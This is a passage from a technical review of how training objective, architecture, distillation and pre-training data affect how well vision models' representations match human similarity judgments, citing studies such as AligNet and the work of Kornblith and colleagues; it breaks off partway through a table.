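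Sucholutsky and Griffiths also found only a weak, U-shaped relationship between accuracy and alignment. *The challenge of representation learning* (2023), which tested a range of vision models on other human ratings and response times, reports that more accurate models did not predict perceived similarity better. Developers therefore can't assume that making a classifier more accurate will also make its representation more human-like.

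### What later studies add

The survey's models all date from 2022 or earlier. Judging by their names, they include no image/text models such as CLIP and no networks from DINO, a widely used self-supervised family. The five findings therefore mostly concern classifiers and may not apply to later general-purpose vision models.

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compares 86 pretrained models, this time including image/text models, with people who had to learn categories and continuous relationships from natural images. Training set size was a core determinant of how well a model's representation matched people's choices, and contrastive training on images and text was common among the models that did well. This supports the survey's ImageNet-21k finding with a different kind of human data, though this study also used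 downloaded models.

Other work suggests that averaging over six image sets hides differences between the sets. In *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024), two VGG-based networks tended to predict human similarity judgments best overall, but came first in only three of six image categories. Barlow Twins, a self-supervised network, did best on the mixed category. One architecture can therefore rank above others for furniture and below them for fruit.

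*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compares networks within the same family against brain recordings, using ResNets of 18 to 152 layers and ResMLPs of 12 to 36 layers with different kinds of training. A relationship between pre-training and neural alignment that first appeared in ConvNeXt also held in ResMLP, so it is unlikely to depend on convolution.

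The most direct way to deal with confounding is to train models specifically for comparison. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) uses a collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers whose developers systematically varied model size, number of training images, number of passes through those images, augmentation and regularisation. Researchers can change one of these factors while holding the others fixed, which is rarely possible with unrelated pretrained models. But the human data in that study are ratings of how badly distortions such as noise or blur damage a photograph, so its results may not apply to the similarities between objects that Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured.

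## Architecture family compared with training objective

Downloaded models usually differ in both architecture and objective, so separating the two effects requires networks that differ in only one. Muttenthaler and colleagues used two such groups, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet-1k. The first contains sixteen architectures trained with the same objective, and the second contains ResNet-50 networks trained with many objectives. Human alignment barely varied in the first group but varied a lot in the second, which is their main evidence that the objective matters and the architecture does not.

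### Sixteen architectures with one objective

The sixteen networks come from *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018). They are five Inception networks, three ResNets, three DenseNets, three MobileNets and two NASNets, whose layout came from an automated search. Kornblith and colleagues retrained them all with the same settings because the public versions differed in regularisation. For Inception networks, changing four training settings shifted ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but it changed how useful the penultimate layer was for new tasks about as much as switching from the worst of the sixteen architectures to the best.

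The sixteen networks, when trained the same way, have a zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy of about 50% to 52%. Inception-V1 scores 50.43%, ResNet-50 51.02% and NASNet-L 51.68%, even though NASNet-L is seven percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than Inception-V1. Fitting a linear map to human choices raises all sixteen to between 54.97% and 56.05%.

Changing the training recipe can make a bigger difference than changing the architecture. In the same results, the retrained ResNet-152 has a probing accuracy of 56.04%. Another ResNet-152, also trained with softmax cross-entropy on ImageNet-1k, reaches 50.74%, even though it is three points more accurate on ImageNet. The 5.3-point gap in probing accuracy is about five times the spread among the sixteen architectures.

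However, all sixteen are convolutional networks. Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k do much worse. A Base-size ViT trained with softmax cross-entropy scores 42.02% zero-shot, nearly ten points below NASNet-L, although the two are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. Four other transformers, trained with a different loss, score between 37.0% and 40.3%. These transformers had their own training recipes, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone, but the controlled comparison can't rule out an architectural effect either. It supports the narrower conclusion that, among convolutional networks trained the same way, the choice of architecture makes little difference to human alignment on THINGS.

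### One architecture with many objectives

The ResNet-50s come from *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which compares nine objectives and ways of regularising the last layer. Six of them show how much the scores vary:

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine softmax | 77.86% | 0.641 | 52.82% |
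| Softmax with dropout | 77.42% | 0.461 | 51.26% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.83% | 0.517 | 51.05% |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 76.94% | 0.349 | 50.89% |
| Logit penalty | 77.67% | 0.601 | 47.67% |
| Label smoothing | 77.63% | 0.420 | 45.78% |

The accuracies are from Muttenthaler and colleagues, and the class separation values are from Kornblith and colleagues. Cosine softmax computes each logit from the angle between the image's representation and the class's weights. Logit normalisation divides the logits by their norm, and the logit penalty discourages large logits. Label smoothing changes the network's training targets.

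The six networks score within one point of each other on ImageNet but differ by up to seven points in human alignment. Kornblith and colleagues trained eight networks for each objective and found that class separation hardly varied among networks trained with the same objective, so a gap of several points is unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run.

### How an objective changes the distances between images

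Class separation measures how tightly a network groups images of the same class in its penultimate layer. Kornblith and colleagues define it as

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

where d_within is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between images of the same class, and d_total is the average over all images, with every class weighted equally. A value near 0 means that images of one class are no closer together than any others, and a value of 1 means that each class has collapsed to a single direction.

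Class separation doesn't predict human alignment in the table. Cosine softmax and the logit penalty both produce tight classes, but their alignment differs by five points. One likely reason is that the three images in a THINGS triplet always come from different categories, so the answer depends on how the categories are arranged relative to one another, which class separation doesn't measure.

Label smoothing affects that arrangement directly. With cross-entropy, the pressure on the logit of class k is

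p_k − t_k

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to the class and t_k is the target. Training lowers the logit if the result is positive and raises it if the result is negative. Suppose the network sees a beagle and gives "bloodhound" a probability of 0.01 and "banana" a probability of 0.00001. The ordinary target for both wrong classes is 0, so training lowers both logits, though it barely changes the one for "banana".

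Label smoothing replaces the target with a mixture,

t′_k = (1 − α)t_k + α/K

where K is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. With 1,000 classes and an α of 0.1, every wrong class gets a target of 0.0001. Training now lowers the logit for "bloodhound" and raises the one for "banana", which pushes the network towards treating the two as equally likely mistakes. Earlier research that Kornblith and colleagues cite found that label smoothing also encourages the centres of the classes to be equally far apart. If the distances were exactly equal, three objects from different classes would have no odd one out. This would explain the low score of 45.78%, although Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test the mechanism.

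Cosine softmax may do well simply because its training and the odd-one-out score both depend on a representation's direction and ignore its length. Ordinary softmax training, by contrast, can raise the correct logit by making the representation longer. But doing well on the odd-one-out test doesn't make cosine softmax a better objective in general. When Kornblith and colleagues used the fixed penultimate layers to recognise car models, the cosine softmax networks were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the ordinary softmax networks.

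### Why the best layer changes

Kornblith and colleagues also compared the networks layer by layer. Networks trained with different objectives had similar representations through most of their layers and differed consistently only from around the 13th of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. Researchers usually measure alignment in these late layers, where changing the objective has its largest effect.

An ordinary classifier's logits record how strongly an image resembles each of the 1,000 classes, and the loss doesn't force the wrong classes to have equal logits. Images of a beagle and a bloodhound can therefore have similar lists of logits. Label smoothing pushes the wrong logits together and a logit penalty shrinks all the logits, so both can remove some of the information about similarity. This helps explain why ordinary softmax networks match people best at the logits, while other objectives often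 favour the penultimate layer.

The logits have an advantage only on similarity judgments. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained new classifiers on the sixteen architectures' representations, the penultimate layer did better than the logits in nearly every case.

### Contrastive and non-contrastive learning

Self-supervised networks learn without class labels, and many of them learn from pairs of altered copies of the same image. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared seven methods, all with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. The zero-shot scores of six of them were:

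| Method | Training task | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | Contrastive | 66.40% | 47.85% |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 69.68% | 47.28% |
| Barlow Twins | Match two copies without contrasting images | 71.80% | 42.44% |
| SwAV | Match the cluster assignments of two copies | 74.92% | 42.27% |
| RotNet | Identify how far an image has been rotated | 54.93% | 39.83% |
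| Jigsaw | Work out the order of shuffled image pieces | 48.57% | 39.56% |

SimCLR's loss for two copies i and j of one image is

−log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ exp(s_ik/τ)]

where s is cosine similarity, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences, and the sum covers every other image k in the batch, including j. The loss falls when the two copies become more similar to each other or less similar to the remaining images. It has the same form as the softmax used to model odd-one-out choices, since both depend on how similar one pair is compared with others.

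Barlow Twins makes each feature agree between two augmented copies of an image and makes different features uncorrelated across the batch. This prevents the network from giving every image the same representation, but it doesn't directly push the representations of different images apart. SwAV sorts images into clusters and trains the network to predict one copy's cluster from the other copy.

Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that contrasting an image with others improves human alignment. The gap of about five points is large, and accuracy can't explain it, because the contrastive networks were less accurate on ImageNet. But this comparison is less controlled than the one between supervised objectives. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 came from one software library, while Barlow Twins and SwAV came from their own developers, so differences in training recipe could explain part of the gap.

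### What remains after fitting to human choices

Fitting a linear map shrinks many of the gaps between objectives. Cosine softmax's lead over the logit penalty falls from 5.2 points to 2.5, with probing accuracies of 56.73% and 54.21%. SimCLR goes from 3.6 points behind ordinary softmax to 0.4 points ahead, at 56.37%. Its representation evidently contains as much of the relevant information as the softmax classifier's, but weights that information less suitably.

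Squared error pushes the correct logit towards a fixed value and the others towards zero. A ResNet-50 trained this way still reaches only 49.87% after fitting, six points below ordinary softmax. It also has by far the highest class separation, at 0.845. The network may have discarded differences between images that a linear map can't restore.

In Muttenthaler and colleagues' table, SimCLR's lead over Barlow Twins grows from 4.8 points before fitting to 5.9 points afterwards. They write that fitting also narrowed the differences among self-supervised methods that learn from two copies of an image, but their table doesn't show this for the methods listed above. After fitting, SwAV and Barlow Twins, at 51.79% and 50.50%, are close to RotNet and Jigsaw, at 50.82% and 50.11%. The advantage of contrastive learning on this task therefore isn't due only to how the features are weighted.

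### Adversarially robust training

A very small change to an image's pixels can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training counters this by finding, at each step, the small change that most increases the loss and then training the network on the altered image. In symbols, it minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the image, y its label, δ the change to the pixels and ε the largest change allowed.

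Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, tested whether images that a network treats as identical also look alike to people. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the network's representation nearly matched that of a chosen photograph. They showed people the result and asked whether it looked more like the photograph or the original noise.

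People chose the photograph 5.33% of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 99.50% of the time for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training produced similar improvements for ResNet-18 (from 0% to 93.17%) and VGG-16 (from 0% to 95.50%), but it lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.13% to 62.83%.

Architecture did matter on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With adversarial training, people chose the target image 98.67% of the time for a DenseNet and 96.00% for ResNet-18, but only 38.83% for VGG-16. Nanda and colleagues conclude that residual connections, the shortcuts used in ResNets, help networks learn human-like invariances. The ImageNet results weaken that conclusion because VGG-16, which has no residual connections, did slightly better than ResNet-18.

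They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by combining adversarial training with SimCLR's contrastive loss. During the early and middle stages of training, this combination beat the best supervised network, as measured by an automatic estimate of perceived similarity rather than human answers. This fits the advantage of contrastive learning on THINGS, though the two tests measure different properties.

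The near-perfect scores also depend on how the matching images are found. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that matched the network's representation but looked different from the photograph, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored only 14% on the automatic measure, and most other networks scored close to zero. Even a robust network therefore represents some very different-looking images the same way.

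The test also measures only which changes a network ignores, so a network could pass it and still represent lizards as more similar to fruit than to cats. The 491-model survey could be used to check whether adversarial training also improves human alignment, because it includes eight sizes of EfficientNet, each trained with and without a form of adversarial training called AdvProp.

### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

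More recent work is mostly about what makes models similar to one another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image sets. It measured how similar each pair of models was on one set, then checked whether the same pairs were similar on the others. The training objective had the most influence on how well these similarities carried over. They were most stable among self-supervised models and least stable between image/text models and supervised classifiers. Convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly in this stability.

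However, the result could partly reflect training data. Only image/text models were trained on the largest image collections, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k were supervised classifiers. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap makes the effects of data and training objective hard to separate.

Mahner ran more controlled comparisons, including one of 64 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, 21 of them transformers. The outcome measured was universality, the extent to which the dimensions of a model's representation recur in other models. Architecture accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation in universality. This effect was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 29%, so a moderate effect is still possible.

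A second comparison used ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different visual tasks. The type of task accounted for an estimated 60% of the variation. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. This supports the view that the objective matters more than the architecture, but only indirectly. Universality and accuracy on human odd-one-out choices had a correlation of 0.76, so a design choice could still affect one without the other.

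Mahner found no significant difference between contrastive and non-contrastive methods. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Mahner counted Barlow Twins and SwAV as contrastive, whereas Muttenthaler and colleagues counted them as non-contrastive. Mahner also compared only ten networks, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

No study has yet used human judgments in a controlled comparison that includes transformers. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tests similarity measures on 35 networks that would suit such a comparison. They include supervised and self-supervised versions of both convolutional networks and transformers, trained on the same data. The study treats Swin and ConvNeXt as separate families because Swin is a transformer that borrows from convolutional networks, and ConvNeXt is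 a convolutional network that borrows from transformers. Scoring these models against human judgments would show whether the low scores of ImageNet-trained transformers come from their architecture.

### Why the 491-model survey still shows family clusters

If architecture matters so little, differences in training recipes might explain the family clusters that Sucholutsky and Griffiths found. MobileNets had low to medium alignment in the survey, but the three that Kornblith, Shlens and Le retrained reach probing accuracies of 54.98% to 55.17%, within about a percentage point of the retrained ResNets. MobileNets' disadvantage may therefore come mostly from how developers usually train them.

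BEiT's very low alignment could come from its pre-training, because predicting the content of hidden patches doesn't directly reward the network for representing two photographs of dogs similarly. But BEiT, like the other models in the survey, was also trained to classify ImageNet images, so this explanation holds only if the effects of pre-training survive that later stage. The survey includes Base-size BEiT and DeiT models with the same patch and image sizes. DeiT is also a vision transformer but was trained directly on labels, so comparing the two would vary the training while keeping the architecture largely fixed.

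Differences in the human judgments could also explain the disagreement. Five of the six image sets in the survey cover a single category, such as furniture or fruit, while THINGS triplets compare objects from 1,854 categories. Architecture might affect fine distinctions of shape and texture within a category, while the objective might mainly determine how broad categories are arranged. Neither study tested this, and the two other datasets that Muttenthaler and colleagues used don't settle it because they also mix many kinds of object.

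Some evidence makes the hypothesis plausible. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models ranked differently depending on which concept decided a triplet. ResNets trained with cosine softmax did best on vehicles, where image/text models were among the worst, but models trained on ImageNet did worst on an animal-related concept. Ciernik and colleagues found that the similarities between image/text models and supervised classifiers differed considerably between single-domain and multi-domain image sets.

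A direct test would be to score the sixteen retrained architectures and the ResNet-50s trained with different objectives on the survey's six image sets. If the architectures' scores differed noticeably on the single-category sets, the choice of judgments would explain at least part of the disagreement. If the scores were still nearly the same, training recipes would be the more likely cause of the clusters among convolutional networks.

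## Knowledge distillation

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had more evidence for distillation than for any other design choice, and it seemed to improve both human alignment and learning from a few examples. Their survey doesn't show whether the gain comes from distillation itself or from the particular teacher, because nearly all the distilled models learned from the same kind of teacher.

### How a student learns from a teacher

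In the standard method, from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher first classifies each training image. Trained classifiers tend to put nearly all the probability on one class, which leaves the others too small to affect the student much. Dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax spreads the probabilities out:

q_k = exp(v_k/T) / Σ exp(v_j/T)

Here v_k is the teacher's logit for class k. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and higher temperatures give more even ones. These probabilities are called soft targets. An ordinary label is a hard target, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class.

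The student's loss has two parts. One compares its probabilities at the same high temperature, p^T, with the soft targets, and the other compares its ordinary probabilities, p, with the label y:

L = w T² H(q, p^T) + (1 − w) H(y, p)

H(a, b) is the cross-entropy, −Σ a_k log b_k, and w sets the balance between the loss terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the label had much less weight than the soft targets. The gradients from the soft targets shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T², so without the factor T², raising the temperature would also reduce the teacher's influence.

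At very high temperatures, minimizing the soft-target loss amounts to making the student's logits equal the teacher's, apart from a constant added to all of them. This may matter for human alignment, since ordinary classifiers match people's odd-one-out choices best at the logits. At lower temperatures, the teacher's most negative logits have little effect on the student. Hinton and colleagues found that this helped when the student was much too small to learn everything the teacher had learned.

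### What a hard label leaves out

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, and the teacher's probabilities for a photograph of a dog are 0.799 for "dog", 0.2 for "wolf" and 0.001 for "car". The student's possible targets are:

| Class | Hard label | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.799 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Wolf | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Car | 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

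The teacher gives "wolf" 200 times the probability of "car", while the hard label gives both zero. If a student early in training gives each of them 0.1, the hard label pushes both logits down equally, whereas the soft targets at T = 1 push "car" down and "wolf" up. Raising the temperature to 4 makes the target for "car" large enough to affect training but shrinks the ratio between the two targets from 200 to less than 4.

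Hard labels also lose information about how similar two images are. The label vectors for a dog, a wolf and a car all have a cosine similarity of zero with one another, so there is no odd one out. Suppose the teacher gives the wolf photograph the same probabilities as the dog photograph, but with "dog" and "wolf" swapped, and gives the car photograph 0.998 for "car" and 0.001 for each animal. The soft targets for the dog and the wolf then have a similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.002 for the dog and the car. The car is now the odd one out, as it would be for most people. A student trained on hard labels may still represent dogs and wolves similarly because they look alike, but its training doesn't reward this.

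Hinton and colleagues used handwritten digits to show how much a student can learn from soft targets. They removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave that class for other digits. The student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one number, its overall bias against answering "3".

The benefit depends on the teacher having such information. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that label smoothing is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability. Label smoothing lowered human alignment by about five points in the ResNet-50 comparison.

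### The convolutional teacher behind the survey's pairs

All the survey's matched pairs for distillation are XCiT or ResMLP networks. In *XCiT*, El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues (2021) used a convolutional teacher and followed the procedure developed for the vision transformer DeiT. In *ResMLP*, Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron (2021) used DeiT's teacher, a convolutional network called RegNetY-16GF. Every pair therefore tests the effect of a convolutional teacher on a different kind of network.

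This could explain the gain in alignment even if distillation has no general benefit. Transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k score well below convolutional networks on THINGS, so a transformer might become more human-like by becoming more like a convolutional network. *Co-advise* (2021) found that a teacher's inductive bias matters more in distillation than its performance does. That study did not examine human similarity judgments, but it makes the explanation more plausible.

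The accuracy figures also suggest that students gain something from a teacher other than better answers. The largest XCiT reached 82.9% on ImageNet without a teacher and 84.9% with one. El-Nouby and colleagues' reference to DeiT's procedure suggests that the teacher was RegNetY-16GF, which scores 82.9%. If so, the student gained two points from a teacher no more accurate than the student was without it. For ResMLP, Touvron and colleagues suggest that distillation may help by acting as regularisation, since these networks tend to overfit.

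DeiT may not have been trained with soft targets. Its developers preferred a form of distillation that uses only the teacher's top class, as a second label, and discards the other probabilities. A student trained this way never receives the 0.2 probability for "wolf". It can still learn from the teacher, because if random cropping removes most of the dog from a photograph, the teacher labels what is left.

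Training length is another possible confounder. Touvron and colleagues say they trained their distilled ResMLPs on the same schedule as DeiT, which gives no reason to think that extra training explains the gain. A reanalysis should still check the number of passes through the data for each XCiT pair. The distilled XCiTs that take larger images also had an extra round of fine-tuning, which is another reason to leave them out.

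The survey's results could help test the convolutional explanation, because its list includes `regnety_160`, a network with the same design as the teacher. If the explanation is right, that network should have higher human alignment than the undistilled students, and the distilled students should score closer to it than the undistilled ones do. The list also includes a distilled ResNet-50, which could help show whether a convolutional student benefits too. But its closest undistilled relative may have had different pre-training data, so a difference between the two might not be due to distillation.

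### AligNet's human-like teacher

AligNet tests the teacher's role more directly by comparing a teacher fitted to human judgments with the same teacher before fitting. Muttenthaler and colleagues posted the work in 2024 and published it in *Nature* on 12 November 2025. The name AligNet refers to both the method and the set of artificial similarity judgments it produces.

The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, an image/text model, which scores 44.24% on THINGS without any fitting. The researchers froze its weights and fitted a linear map to human choices, with two changes to the usual method. First, the map had to reproduce the estimated probability of people choosing each pair instead of individual answers, so a triplet that divides people remains uncertain for the teacher. Second, they replaced the penalty on large entries in W with

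λ‖W − cI‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a representation unchanged, and c is the average of the entries on W's diagonal. This penalises any change other than rescaling the whole representation, which helps to keep closely related images together. The fitted teacher scores 61.70% on THINGS, where the authors put the noise ceiling at 66.67%.

The researchers then used this teacher in place of people, because networks fine-tuned directly on THINGS overfitted to its small set of images. This fine-tuning nearly always made the network worse at recognising ImageNet classes from a single example. They ran about 1.28 million ImageNet images through the teacher and sorted them into 500 clusters by their representations. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's similarities gave a probability for each of the three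 possible pairs in a triplet. Labels like these, which come from a model instead of people, are called pseudo-labels.

Finally, each student learned to reproduce those probabilities. If t_m is the teacher's probability for pair m and s_m is the student's, the loss is

L = average over triplets of [Σ t_m log(t_m/s_m)] + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. For a fixed teacher, it differs from the cross-entropy used with soft targets only by a constant, so this is ordinary distillation with three pairs of images in place of the classes. The second part keeps the student's weights θ close to their original values θ₀.

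Because the loss compares similarities, the student doesn't need class scores, and its representation can have a different length from the teacher's. Training also adjusts all the student's weights, which can change the representation far more than a linear map can. For a Base-size ViT trained to classify ImageNet images, a linear map fitted directly to human choices raised the THINGS score from 34.92% to 45.47%, while AligNet raised it to 60.45%. For a Base-size SigLIP student, the linear map reached 61.53%, and AligNet added only one more point.

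### The Levels test set

The researchers also collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, to test broad and fine distinctions separately. In total, 473 people took part, and five people saw each triplet. The images come from ImageNet, which has so many dog and bird classes that they would dominate a random sample. The researchers therefore grouped the ImageNet classes into 717 broader ones and sampled evenly from those.

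The table gives the level of human agreement for each type of triplet and the range of scores across seven students:

| Triplet type | Images shown | Human agreement | Students before AligNet | Students after AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | Three different categories | 61.92% | 35.45–57.38% | 65.70–68.60% |
| Fine-grained | One category | 65.92% | 40.75–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% |
| Class-boundary | Two from one category, one from another | 89.21% | 70.37–93.67% | 93.09–94.24% |

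Student models can score above the level of human agreement. Human agreement is how often one person's answer matches the majority of the others who saw the triplet, while a student's score is how often its answer matches the majority answer. Individuals sometimes give unusual answers, so a model that reliably picks the most common answer can score higher than the average person.

After AligNet training, the best and worst students were only 1.15 points apart on class-boundary triplets, the easiest of the three types. Several students did well on these from the start. On fine-grained triplets, the gap was still four points, and DINOv1, a self-supervised transformer, did not improve.

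AligNet also made students uncertain about the same triplets that people found hard. The researchers measured a student's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the three pairs, and difficulty for people by how long they took to answer. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between the two measures was between −0.014 and 0.184 before training and between 0.479 and 0.506 afterwards.

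Levels and AligNet's training triplets both use ImageNet images, so Levels is not a completely independent test. But the students also improved on other images. On the 118 natural images that people had arranged on a screen, the Base-size ViT's correlation with human similarities rose from 0.056 to 0.748.

### The same teacher without human data

The most important control repeats the procedure without fitting the teacher to human choices. The students still learn from SigLIP's similarities on ImageNet triplets, but no human judgments are involved. The scores on THINGS were:

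| Student | Original training | Original network | After unfitted teacher | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Classification | 39.28% | 49.97% | 59.44% |
| ViT-B | Classification | 34.92% | 47.47% | 60.45% |
| ViT-L | Classification | 34.84% | 49.30% | 60.75% |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 40.58% | 46.97% | 62.11% |
| DINOv1 | Self-supervised | 46.75% | 47.91% | 60.56% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 51.24% | 49.49% | 62.13% |
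| SigLIP-B | Matching images and text | 43.20% | 46.44% | 62.54% |

The unfitted teacher helped most students, but much less than the fitted one. It gave the three ImageNet classifiers about half of their total gain from AligNet and DINOv1 less than a tenth, while DINOv2 became less human-like.

DINOv2's scores also fell on all three parts of Levels, including a drop from 57.38% to 49.37% on coarse-grained triplets. The score of ViT-L, the largest of the classifiers, fell only on class-boundary triplets, from 93.67% to 93.18%.

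To check whether people agreed with the changes, Muttenthaler and colleagues selected 200 pairs of images from the same category on which the two retrained versions of ViT-B disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the images in each pair were. The ratings correlated at 0.641 with the AligNet version's similarities and at −0.122 with the other version's. These figures exaggerate the overall difference between the versions, because the researchers chose the pairs for maximum disagreement. They also told participants to judge meaning and ignore superficial visual features, which favours a network organised by meaning.

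The human data mattered much less for other abilities. Most of the students' improvement in recognising new classes from one example came from SigLIP and the training procedure. Fitting the teacher to the human data added a small but statistically significant amount.

### What the control implies for the survey

The AligNet researchers also scored their students on the six sets of rated photographs used in the survey, so their control is also a separate test of the survey's finding. Averaged over the six sets, ViT-B's Spearman correlation with people's ratings was 0.21 before distillation, 0.42 after distillation from the unfitted teacher and 0.49 after AligNet. Distillation from the unfitted teacher raised the average for six of the seven students, the exception being DINOv1, which fell from 0.44 to 0.43.

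Distillation can therefore raise alignment on these ratings even when the teacher has not been fitted to human judgments and is not a convolutional network. This weakens the idea that the survey's result depends entirely on convolutional teachers. It doesn't rule the idea out for XCiT and ResMLP, because AligNet used a different loss and a teacher trained on a huge collection of captioned images, and it fine-tuned networks that were already trained.

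Fitting the teacher to human data helped most on the mixed image set, where it raised the students' correlations by a further 0.21 to 0.32. On the five single-category sets, the average change ranged from almost nothing to 0.07. Those five sets make up five-sixths of the survey's score, so an ordinary teacher could look nearly as good on the survey as one fitted to human data.

### Self-distillation

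DINO, the method behind DINOv1, uses distillation without a separately trained teacher. *Self-supervision for medical image classification* (2023) describes how it works. Student and teacher have the same architecture, and the training program cuts each image into two large crops and several small ones. The teacher processes only the large crops. The student learns to match the teacher's output for the same image, using a softmax and cross-entropy as in ordinary distillation but no class labels. The teacher's weights follow the student's as a moving average:

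θ_teacher ← m θ_teacher + (1 − m) θ_student

When m is close to 1, the teacher changes slowly and gives the student a fairly stable target. But the teacher's weights come entirely from earlier versions of the student, so the teacher can't pass on another network's inductive bias or knowledge of human judgments.

DINOv1 nevertheless matches people better than an ordinary classifier. The AligNet study includes one of each, both Base-size vision transformers trained on ImageNet. DINOv1 scores 46.75% on THINGS, compared with 34.92% for the classifier, and leads by 17 points on fine-grained Levels triplets. But DINO also differs from the classifier in using no labels and in rewarding the network for giving similar outputs to different parts of the same image, and either difference could be responsible.

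XCiT would allow a better comparison because El-Nouby and colleagues trained it with labels alone, with labels and a convolutional teacher, and with DINO. Scoring all three versions of one XCiT size on the same human judgments would show whether self-distillation and an outside teacher give similar benefits. Separating the effect of DINO's moving-average teacher from that of its crops would also require a version trained with the crops but without the teacher.

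### When the teacher sets the result

In the AligNet experiments, the students ended up with THINGS scores close to their teacher's, whatever their original training. Their scores originally spanned 16 points. They all fell between 46% and 50% after training with the unfitted teacher, which scores 44.24%, and between 59% and 63% after training with the fitted teacher, which scores 61.70%.

The effect of distillation also depended on whether the student started with a lower or higher score than the teacher. THINGS and the three parts of Levels give 28 comparisons between a student and the unfitted teacher. Distillation raised the student's score in 19 of the 20 comparisons where it started below the teacher, but in only three of the eight where it started above. An unfitted teacher is thus likely to help a student that matches people less well than the teacher does, and may harm one that matches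 them better. The harm is less certain, because DINOv2 alone accounts for four of the six declines overall.

The procedure itself has some effect, since every student scored two to six points higher than the unfitted teacher on THINGS. This may be because each triplet combines two images from one cluster with one from another, which emphasises broad categories more than SigLIP's original training did. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that random triplets worked worse for learning new classes from one example, so the choice of triplets affects what students learn.

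All the students were vision transformers, so AligNet can't show whether a convolutional student would end up equally close to the teacher. The researchers chose a single architecture because earlier work had found that architecture made no significant difference to human alignment.

A ViT-B trained on the AligNet triplets from random starting weights came close to the pretrained students on THINGS, so the teacher's pseudo-labels were almost enough, without pretraining, to produce human-like similarities. Pretraining still mattered for recognition. Given one example of each ImageNet class, this network recognised about 27% of test images, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

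## Pre-training on larger and more varied image sets

AligNet's students learned from a teacher that had been trained on a huge collection of captioned images. A network can also train directly on a larger image set, and both the 491-model survey and the 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained this way aligned better with humans. But changing the image set changes several things at once, and neither study separates their effects.

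### What changes with the image set

ImageNet-21k has about 11 times as many images as ImageNet-1k and about 22 times as many classes. More images make accidental cues less reliable. For example, if most training photographs of lizards show green leaves, a network can use the leaves to recognise lizards, and its representation may then place lizards near plants. A larger collection is more likely to include lizards on sand, which the network can't recognise from leaves.

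A training set with more classes forces a network to distinguish objects it could otherwise treat alike. It also covers more kinds of object. Many of the 1,854 kinds in the THINGS dataset have no class of their own in ImageNet-1k, which has only 1,000 classes.

The labels in ImageNet-21k also differ in breadth. Ridnik and colleagues sorted its classes into 11 levels, from broad ones such as "animal", "food" and "artifact" to narrow ones such as "whitetip shark". They treat this mixture as an obstacle to training, but it could help human alignment. Suppose 30% of cow photographs and 30% of dog photographs are labeled "animal", and the rest are labeled "cow" or "dog". A network that can't predict which photographs got the broad label does best by giving "animal" a probability of 0.3 and the specific class 0.7. Its probabilities for a cow and a dog then have a cosine similarity of 0.16. With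 only specific labels, the similarity would be zero, the same as for a cow and a chair.

Training length usually changes too, since one pass through ImageNet-21k takes about ten times as many steps.

### Matched vision transformers

The best matched pairs come from Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, who trained vision transformers of several sizes on both image sets with the same code. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored four sizes on THINGS. In the names below, S, B and L stand for small, base and large, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels:

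| Measure | Model | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | ViT-S/32 | 40.28% | 46.16% | +5.9 |
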